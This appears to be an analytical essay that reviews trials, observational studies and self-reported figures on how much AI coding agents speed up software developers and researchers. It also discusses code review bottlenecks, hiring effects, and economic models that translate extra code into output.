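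Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they didn't submit certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore couldn't measure any time AI would have saved on those tasks. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they submitted when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks when working without AI but complete them with it, the no-AI tasks that remain make working without AI look faster than it is.

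Even completed tasks had become difficult to time, because some developers now worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on another task for the 50 minutes it takes to run, and then checks its work for 15 minutes. The job has taken 75 minutes from start to finish, but only 25 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, AI has either added 25% to the time or cut it by 58%, depending on whether the developer reports 75 minutes or 25.

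Finally, the two versions of a task weren't always equivalent. Some developers reported differences in code quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Some also said that with agents they now attempted different kinds of work that AI was better at. Saving time on those tasks might be worth more or less to them than saving the same time on their old ones.

METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. This seems right, because most of the known problems would hide a speed-up rather than create one, and the estimates lean towards a speed-up anyway. However, this makes only the direction of the change likely, and the true saving could be 10% or 40%.

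### How withheld tasks hide a speed-up

An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 120 minutes by hand. AI cuts the time to 115 minutes on six of them and to 40 minutes on the other four.

All ten tasks would take the developer 1,200 minutes by hand and 6 × 115 + 4 × 40 = 850 minutes with AI, which is 29% less.

Suppose the developer is unwilling to do those last four by hand and submits only the other six. The trial then compares 115 minutes with 120 and finds a saving of about 4%. Most of the saving is missing from the result, even though the coin toss was fair and everyone reported their times honestly.

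The error is much smaller if only some developers withhold the tasks that suit AI. Suppose ten developers each have the same ten tasks, and four of them withhold those tasks while the other six submit everything. The submitted tasks would take 10,080 minutes by hand and 7,860 with AI, so the trial would show a saving of 22% instead of the true 29%.

METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. METR says that a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias. But nobody knows what the missing tasks were, and a few that AI cut from 20 hours to 2 could change the total a lot.

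### Which tasks and developers gained most?

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examines the tasks developers submitted for signs that they withheld those AI would speed up most. If they did, submitted tasks with high forecast time savings should show larger effects than the rest.

In TFD, experienced developers finished tasks modestly faster with AI, saving 6% of their time across the whole sample. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. The biggest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

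TFD then made a deliberately generous guess about the missing data, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were absent and that these resembled the ones with the largest measured gains. Under those assumptions, the overall time saving is about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup.

This is a useful check on how much selection might matter, but it doesn't give a corrected result. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margins of error. The assumption that half the data are missing is probably an overestimate, given what METR's percentages refer to. But the missing tasks could be quite unlike any that developers submitted. TFD's guess can't account for a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, because developers kept such tasks out of the trial.

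The reanalysis weakens one common defence of agents, that nearly every developer works several times as fast with them but kept the best examples out of the trial. If that were true, one would expect some very large savings to remain among the more than 800 tasks, but the largest estimated saving for any developer who stayed in the trial was 25%. Any enormous speed gains would have to be concentrated in the work or the people that the trial missed, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

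### Trials since the follow-up

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, from May 2026, classifies all the studies it reviews as tests of autocomplete or chat. METR's trials don't quite fit that description because many of their developers used agents, but most of the published evidence does concern earlier tools. Several newer experiments have included people working without AI, though each was designed to test a narrower question than METR's.

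Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only marginally faster, according to PPC Land, and averaged 50% in a quiz on what they had just used, against 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. People who used AI to explain things scored higher than those who had it do the work. Because the trial tested people learning something new, it is weak evidence about experts doing familiar work. But it suggests that developers who use AI may understand less of their own code, a drawback that METR's measurements of completion time would not capture.

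Code written with AI may be no harder for other people to work with. Borg (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with AI and others without it. New participants then extended the code without AI, and their results did not differ significantly based on whether the original developer had used AI.

In the laboratory study *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), participants had 25 minutes to complete a set of programming subtasks. The AI users had a higher completion rate on every subtask, and all ten people who solved everything correctly were AI users. The second finding isn't decisive, because 62 participants had AI and only 14 didn't. If AI made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that all ten came from the AI group.

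METR has since piloted a trial that avoids the problem of refusals by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning only the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot. This design can compare two models, but it can't show how either compares with working without AI.

A larger trial of a current coding agent involved social scientists, who write code to analyse data. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The control group could still use AI, and 35% used it for analysis, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code. The trial therefore probably understates the difference between using an agent and using no AI.

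The researchers who received Claude Code started 14% more projects than the control group, but they hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper. The extra projects may also get held up at stages where a coding agent helps less, such as interpreting the results or getting them past reviewers.

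## Does more code become more software?

So far, more code has only partly turned into more software. Developers who adopt coding agents write several times as much code as before, but their releases go up by much less, and companies that buy agents have not clearly finished more work. Most of the evidence comes from observational studies, in which researchers follow developers or firms that chose to adopt AI. These studies can cover thousands of people doing their normal jobs, but without random assignment it is harder to be sure that AI caused the changes.

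### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools. They followed more than 100,000 developers for 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. With an increase of 180%, someone who used to record 10 commits a week would record 28.

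The gains mostly shrink on the way from code to finished product.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

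Autonomous agents can't publish releases, so the combined figure for releases includes only the other two generations. They do open pull requests themselves, and they raised the number of pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. The effect seems to depend on which steps a tool takes over, as well as how much code it writes.

People often try a new tool just as they start a burst of work, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers now use AI privately, so a present-day comparison group could include many hidden users. They also ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid account) and Docker (which packages software). Commits jumped when developers adopted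 either tool, but the increase soon faded to 23% for Docker and to no clear effect for GitHub Pro. A burst of work is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 109% increase with interactive agents.

The percentages in the table exaggerate the growth in total output, because they average each developer's own percentage change. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3, and another from 20 to 24. Their average increase is 110%, but their combined commits rise only 29%, from 21 to 27. The real data have this pattern, with interactive agents raising commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

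The figures for releases could instead be too low. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave out everyone with no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. That left only 2,800 of more than 17,000 Claude Code adopters, and excluded anyone who used an agent to publish their first program. Releases also vary in size. A team that puts out a new version every month can double the number of improvements in each one and still make 12 releases a year.

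The averages also combine tools with very different results. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but by about 1% among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent and hardly at all among Codex adopters. The margins of error are wide, and people who chose Claude Code early on may already have been more skilled. Among the earliest Claude Code adopters, the effect on commits fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that better models mattered more than practice.

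### More apps, but no more use

A count of releases doesn't show whether anyone wants them, so Demirer and colleagues also tracked new programs in four online stores. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play recovered to about 60,000 a month after a long decline to about 42,000. Additions to SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not accelerate.

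Total use of new apps did not rise. For three of the stores, the economists added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for iPhone and Android apps were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024, and those for Chrome extensions kept falling, as they had before agents arrived. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

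The new apps may be worse, or there may be too many of them competing for the same people's attention. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The new apps may also have value even though use is flat, because people can switch from an older app to a better one without spending more time on their phones. Demirer and colleagues reply that apps that suit people's tastes better should each find at least a small audience, and a growing share of new apps don't.

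That is a good argument about apps meant for the general public, but a weaker one about a program somebody writes for a family or a chess club, which may be worth having even with six users. App store data also doesn't cover the software that companies write for their own use, and these counts of new apps leave out improvements to existing ones.

### What 718 companies finished

Chen and Stratton could see some of that missing work in data from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track what their engineering teams do. The data cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

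Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that buy agents at different times. If one company buys agents in March and a similar one buys them in October, the second shows how the first might have developed over the summer without them. Firms usually need security checks, legal approval and a small trial before they buy, and Chen and Stratton argue that the length of this process has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. If growing firms rushed their purchases through, the estimated effect of agents would include some growth that agents didn't cause.

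After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants, which suggested code or answered questions, had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5%. Of these, only the 9% increase in commits was statistically clear.

The firms' finished work rose much less, if at all. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a program where teams list their tasks. An issue is resolved once the work is running in the live product. They also counted epics, projects or features made up of many issues. The estimated effects on both were slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For agents, the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. An increase of 5% or even 10% would still fit the data, so this is evidence against a large gain but not proof that there was none.

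Counting issues can miss a rise in output because issues vary in size. If a team with agents puts twice as much work into each issue, it can resolve the same number and still have doubled its output. Chen and Stratton tested for this by using machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change, which makes it less likely that larger issues hid a rise in output.

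The issue count could still miss other gains. A developer who asks an agent to build a small tool for the team may never record an issue for it. The number of issues may also depend on how much work managers plan, so a team that finishes early might spend the extra time on testing or work fewer hours. The count also doesn't measure how well each issue was resolved.

The estimates also use each firm's adoption date, so they average over engineers who use agents all day and engineers who never open them. If half of a firm's engineers used agents and the others' output didn't change, a 30% rise in code across the firm would mean a 60% rise among the users. Averaging makes the effect on users look smaller, but it does so for both code and finished work, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

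The biggest limitation may be that Chen and Stratton's data and the GitHub developer histories both stop in March 2026, four months after Opus 4.5 came out. Many firms would barely have had time to buy a tool built on it, let alone change how they worked.

### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton trace much of the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Each change therefore needed more of a colleague's time as the number of changes went up.

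*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

Some of that increase might have happened anyway. Comparing developers with their own earlier output, and with colleagues who weren't using AI in the same month, gives a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though developers had an incentive to meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

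The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company kept up mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% before the target to 68% by the end, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

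This did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The company got through its queue, but it may also have added problems that these measures miss, such as faults that take months to appear and working code that nobody on the team understands any more.

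### Where the studies disagree

Microsoft has also published results from its own engineers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the company's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI, a similar agent from GitHub, between January and April 2026. The researchers estimated how many pull requests adopters would have merged without the tools, based on the pull requests of engineers who used neither. Adopters merged about 24% more than this estimate, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had begun the previous October, and the method correctly found no effect.

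The 24% is close to Chen and Stratton's 23% for pull requests, but the two measure slightly different things. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot, including an agent, in their code editors, so the 24% is what command-line agents added to older AI tools. It also counts only changes that passed review within 28 days, so it shows that Microsoft's reviewers approved a good deal of extra work, but not whether customers benefited.

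Both figures are well below the 65% that Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents on GitHub. Their average gives occasional contributors, who gained most, the same weight as full-time developers. Microsoft's study left out engineers who merged few pull requests. The tools also rank differently in the two studies. On GitHub, pull requests rose by 146% among Claude Code adopters and by 21% among those who used GitHub's agent in their editor. At Microsoft, engineers merged 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code and 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI. GitHub's editor agent and Copilot CLI are different products, and neither study assigned tools at random, so these results are poor evidence about which tool is better. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

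The Microsoft study gives some reason to doubt that agents are just a novelty. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a burst of extra output that disappeared by the third month. At Microsoft the gain was 29% in February and still 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance.

Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use them. Some or all of this difference may come from how much code they had to write. Engineers with a lot of code to write will both use the agent more often and merge more changes, even if the agent doesn't help, and those with a week full of meetings will do less of both.

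Awan (2026) found a different pattern in a study presented at ESEM, a conference on measuring software work. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agent activity began, and compared them with 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Coding effort stayed about the same, but pull request descriptions became 77% longer and developers tested their work a little more.

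This does not necessarily contradict the large increases in code on GitHub, because Awan studied how developers' own habits changed, while Demirer and colleagues also counted what agents produced. The results on code review are harder to reconcile. Chen and Stratton found that reviews became slower and had more comments after firms adopted agents. Awan found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but the same thing happened in the comparison projects, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

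Different workplaces could explain some of this. Companies may insist on a careful review of every change, while a volunteer with forty pull requests waiting may approve most of them with little checking. Developers in the comparison projects may also have used AI without leaving any public trace, which is why Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from the year before. If so, AI could have affected reviews in both groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would hide the effect.

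### Eight times the code

Economists have a formula for how much output rises when one input becomes abundant and another stays scarce. It is called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, and for software it can be written like this:

output gain = [*w* × *A*^*r* + (1 − *w*)]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*A* is how many times as much code there is as before. The other input, human work reviewing and assembling the code, stays fixed. The weight *w* measures how much output initially depends on code. With a weight of 0.5, 1% more code gives about 0.5% more output. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Wheels and car bodies have an elasticity near zero, because eight times as many wheels won't produce extra cars without more bodies.

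Suppose code and human work have equal weights, so *w* is 0.5, and agents increase the amount of code eightfold. That increase is close to the effect of interactive agents in the GitHub study and to a figure Anthropic has published about its own code. At an elasticity of 0.25, *r* is −3. Eight to the power of −3 is 1/512, or about 0.002. Adding half of that to 0.5 gives 0.501, and raising 0.501 to the power of −1/3 gives 1.26, so output rises by only 26%.

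At an elasticity of 1, the formula simplifies to *A* to the power of *w*. Here that is the square root of 8, so the same code now yields 2.83 times the output. The table shows how sensitive the result is to the elasticity.

| Amount of code | Output at elasticity 0.25 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times |
| 8 times | 1.26 times | 1.78 times | 2.83 times |
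| Unlimited | 1.26 times | 2 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.25, the first doubling of code brings most of the gain, and more code after that adds almost nothing. Extra human work adds far more. If people could also review and assemble twice as much, eight times the code would give about 2.5 times the output.

The middle column corresponds to Fred Brooks's argument about essential and accidental work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 1/(1 − *w*), the same formula Brooks's argument gives when a tool removes a fraction *w* of the work. A lower elasticity gives an even more pessimistic answer than Brooks's, and a higher one gives a more optimistic answer.

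Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from their autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. They applied the formula five times, once for each step from lines to releases, and found that an elasticity of about 0.25 and a weight of about 0.75 best matched the measured gains. With those values, the 228% increase in lines should lead to 54% more files (the measured gain was 51%), 30% more commits (36%), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%).

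That is a good fit. With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, but interactive agents raised them by 20%. If the model is right, agents must also be helping with later steps, such as putting together commits and pull requests.

But the estimate of 0.25 depends heavily on the first step, where a 228% increase in lines becomes a 51% increase in files. If the calculation starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1 fits the autocomplete figures about as well as 0.25 does, and at an elasticity of 1 there is no ceiling. Lines of code are also the least trustworthy measure in the chain, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. Demirer and colleagues point out that developers choose whether to accept each autocomplete suggestion, and that wordy code can't inflate the number of commits or releases. But wordiness in the first step alone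 would make the estimated elasticity too low.

The economists call their model highly stylised and its results suggestive. The model also assumes that human work stays fixed at every later step, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. The measured drop from code to releases is much better established than the exact ceiling the formula gives.

### Fewer new jobs

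If agents let a firm write the same software with fewer people, the effect might appear in employment before it appears in output. Chen and Stratton found no change in employment that they could attribute to AI. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce. Among engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a firm with 100 engineers could have lost a dozen without contradicting the result.

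*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) reports a much larger effect on hiring. The study covers 5,425 big companies that used GitHub's paid service for large organisations. These companies review their contracts on dates set before Copilot existed, and GitHub's salespeople could offer Copilot at each review. Companies with early review dates therefore tended to adopt it earlier, for reasons that had little to do with their hiring plans. Among companies whose adoption depended on this timing, Copilot cut the hiring of technical workers by about 36%, and of junior software engineers by 45%. The number of people leaving did not detectably change.

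The 95% interval for that 36% estimate runs from 3% to 65%. It is wide partly because a contract review raised the chance of having Copilot a year later by only 19 percentage points. Raymond and Dillon therefore had to multiply a small difference in hiring, and any error in it, by about five to estimate the effect of Copilot itself. They also assume that contract reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. The data end in June 2025, so they mostly cover the period when the tools offered autocomplete and chat.

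Hiring can fall a lot while employment falls only a little, so the two studies may both be right. If a firm with 100 engineers normally replaces the 15 who leave each year, a 36% cut in hiring means it takes on about 10 instead and ends the year with 95. Chen and Stratton's data couldn't rule out a 5% decline in employment like this one. But a graduate looking for a first job would find a third fewer openings.

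Payroll records show a similar split between new and established workers across the US economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no sign of widespread job losses from AI up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Most of this gap comes from reduced hiring, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

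Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this a description, not an estimate of what AI caused. Exposed and less exposed jobs had already followed somewhat different paths around the pandemic, and the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each job requires. The gap also remains when they leave out computer occupations, so it is not specific to programmers.

Crane and Soto (2026) find in *AI and Coder Employment* that growth in US programmer employment slowed sharply around the arrival of ChatGPT, and that weakness in the industries that employ programmers doesn't explain the slowdown. They report that the number of jobs was still growing, but much more slowly than before 2022. Coding agents can't have started the slowdown, because it began more than two years before they became common, but they may have prolonged it.

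### A lasting bottleneck or a delay?

The gap between code and software could last if people still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Better agents would then mostly add to the work waiting for people. The low elasticity from the GitHub study points this way, and so does Chen and Stratton's finding that each change took more reviewing. Even perfect automatic review wouldn't give people more time to use new apps.

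Firms may instead need time to reorganise. Using data on American manufacturing from 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that factories that introduced AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and did better only later. Older businesses suffered the largest losses. Half-finished goods also built up early on, much like a backlog of unreviewed pull requests. The comparison with software is limited, because industrial AI often comes with new machinery such as robots, while a software team can start using an agent in an afternoon.

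There are signs of a delay in software too. The company that wanted to double its pull requests did so only in the tenth month, and its developers' output grew as they used AI more. It also automated much of its reviewing soon after setting the target, which other firms may not have done yet. Each generation of tools has taken over later steps than the one before. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary of the GitHub study for MIT's business school, Eastwood reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the remaining bottlenecks.

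But any disappointing result can be explained away as a delay, and so far the gap between gains in commits and gains in releases has not closed as tools improved. With autocomplete, the percentage gain in releases was a bit over a quarter of the gain in commits. With interactive agents, it was a bit under a fifth. Developers using the newer tools released more software in total, but a smaller share of their extra work reached a release.

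The two explanations probably apply to different steps. Review looks like a temporary delay, since at least one company has found a way around it, although nobody yet knows how much quality the company gave up. Choosing what to build and finding people who want it look more like lasting limits, because none of these studies found that agents sped up either one.

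## How far can developers' and laboratories' own figures be trusted?

Many of the largest gains cited in this debate are self-reported. These figures are reasonable evidence that AI helps, but many measure how much faster people finish tasks, which can be far more than the gain in the value of their work. Outsiders also usually can't see the data behind laboratories' figures.

### What 349 technical workers reported

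Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about what they gained from AI tools. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked respondents one question about speed and three about value. For the value questions, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

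The median speed gain was 3x, and the median value gain was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. Some of the variation in the value figures comes from wording alone. Someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's work with it should also say they would have produced half the value in one month without it, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably.

Respondents also recalled a value gain of 1.3x in March 2025 and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR ran its first trial around the earlier date, and the developers who took part believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They were different people, so the trial doesn't refute the 1.3x figure, but it is a reason to be wary of what anyone remembers a year later.

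METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They may know about that trial and correct their estimates for it, or they may overcorrect. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean most other people's answers are too high.

The sample is also unusual because METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, but nobody knows which way that would skew the results.

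### How a fourfold speed gain can be worth much less

METR's example of low-value work is an interactive dashboard that a researcher builds to explore data. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and, without AI, completes four analyses of 10 hours each. With AI, an analysis takes 5 hours, but only six are worth doing that week. The researcher spends the remaining 10 hours on five dashboards, each of which takes 2 hours with AI and would take 20 without it.

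Doing the six analyses and five dashboards by hand would take 6 × 10 + 5 × 20 = 160 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed gain of 4x. If a dashboard is worth a tenth as much as an analysis, the value of the week's work has risen from the equivalent of 4 analyses to 6.5, a gain of about 1.6x. On the four analyses that the researcher would have done anyway, the speed gain is 2x.

The researcher hasn't wasted any time, since a dashboard may well be worth 2 hours once the more valuable analyses are done. But the fourfold figure wrongly counts it as worth 20 hours.

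### Tenfold claims and a month's pay

METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains, or at least that no such increase in value was visible from outside. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity, not in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

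METR confirmed none of the seven claims, but it had public work to check in only two cases. The highest answers in any survey are also the most likely to be exaggerations or misunderstandings, so these seven cases are weak evidence about someone who reported 1.5x.

METR also tried to check the answers against what people would pay to keep AI tools. Someone whose work is twice as valuable with AI should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody actually had to pay, and because it didn't know the salaries and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. Some respondents offered more than their estimated salary.

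A deeper problem is that when an employee's work becomes more valuable, most of the benefit goes to the employer, so the employee might offer little for a tool worth a great deal to the firm. They might also offer a lot for a tool that mainly makes the job more pleasant. METR suggests asking employers instead, and giving respondents a real chance of losing AI for a month.

### Time savings from 5,305 transcripts

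METR (2026) has also tried using records instead of people's memories. Amy Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven METR staff ran in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Deng instructed it to ignore failures, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. To estimate the time people actually spent, Deng counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

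Dividing the first number by the second gave time savings of between about 1.5x and 13x, depending on the person. Deng calls this a soft upper bound on their true gains, for several reasons. GPT-5 usually estimated longer times than people did when Deng compared them on 34 samples. The staff are specialists, so they would have worked faster by hand than a typical experienced engineer. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, about half of the estimated hand-working time was for work the person wouldn't have done without AI. Deng also asked several staff for their own estimates, and all were below the calculated figure.

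The ratio also leaves out work that the transcripts don't cover. Suppose someone spends 4 hours coding with an agent, which makes that work 4x faster, and another 4 hours in meetings. Without the agent, the same day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall gain is 2.5x. The ratio is only a "soft" upper bound on the overall gain because AI could in principle help even more with the work outside the transcripts, though Deng doubts that it did for these seven people.

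The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A trial that assigns tasks one at a time could miss this kind of gain. But the gain may be smaller than it looks, because the extra tasks people run in parallel may be the ones they care least about.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It estimated that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours by hand. A few such days don't prove much, because a contributor can merge a week's work in one day. Outsiders can at least read the code and dispute the estimates, which they can't do with a laboratory's private code.

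### What Anthropic reports about its own staff

The best-known laboratory figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

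Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026 about Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with it as they would have without any AI. They were supposed to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the dashboards. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

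When Anthropic first published the fourfold figure in April, it gave little detail about the question. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that "four times" could mean that staff would take four times as long to repeat last week's work by hand. It could also mean that AI helps the company as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. That is a much bigger claim, and Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the figure in this second sense was only about 1.55x.

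Some of Anthropic's other measures rely on Claude to assess Claude's work. For example, the company reports that its agent succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Faults discovered later wouldn't lower the score.

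In May 2026 METR criticised a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report as evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this judgement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

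Here Anthropic used a survey to argue that its model could do less than people feared. A poorly designed survey is weak evidence for that too, so people who distrust staff surveys with high numbers should also distrust reassuring ones.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers more than doubled their output, even if agents help only with coding. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

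Kwa imagines a researcher who splits a fixed working week between coding and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing. Before AI, each took half the time. Kwa combines the two kinds of work using the same kind of production function that economists applied to the GitHub data. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, the researcher still divides the week evenly, so the amount of code rises eightfold while the amount of other work stays the same. Total output then rises 2.83 times, as in the earlier calculation.

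At lower elasticities, that calculation gave a low ceiling because it kept human work fixed. In Kwa's calculation, the researcher can code less and spend the spare hours on other work.

Take an elasticity of 0.5 and a 40-hour week. The researcher used to spend 20 hours on coding and 20 on everything else. In Kwa's model, coding now takes about 7 hours and everything else gets 33, or 1.66 times as much as before. To produce eight times the code in 7 hours, the researcher must be coding about 23 times as fast. At this elasticity, total output is the harmonic mean of the two increases:

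1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5/1.66) = 2.75

Kwa repeats the calculation for a range of elasticities, and the answer hardly changes.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

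This stability is partly a coincidence. If *w* is the share of time that went on coding before AI and *A* is the increase in code, then for each unit by which the elasticity differs from 1, the logarithm of output changes by roughly

*w*(1 − *w*) × [(ln *A*)²/2 − ln *A*]

The bracket is zero when ln *A* is 2, or when *A* is about 7.4. Eight is so close to this that the whole expression is only 0.02. With 20 times as much code, it would be 0.37, and the elasticity would matter a lot.

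Kwa also considers the likely case that agents speed up unimportant code more than important code. That lowers the range to between 2.33 and 2.66 times, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

### Wordy code, useless code and fun

The result depends heavily on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. Kwa based this on what colleagues and others found reasonable, and admits to being very unsure of it. In the simplest version of the model, output is multiplied by 8 to the power of *w*, where *w* is the share of time researchers used to spend coding, so output doubles if that share was a third and rises by less if it was smaller.

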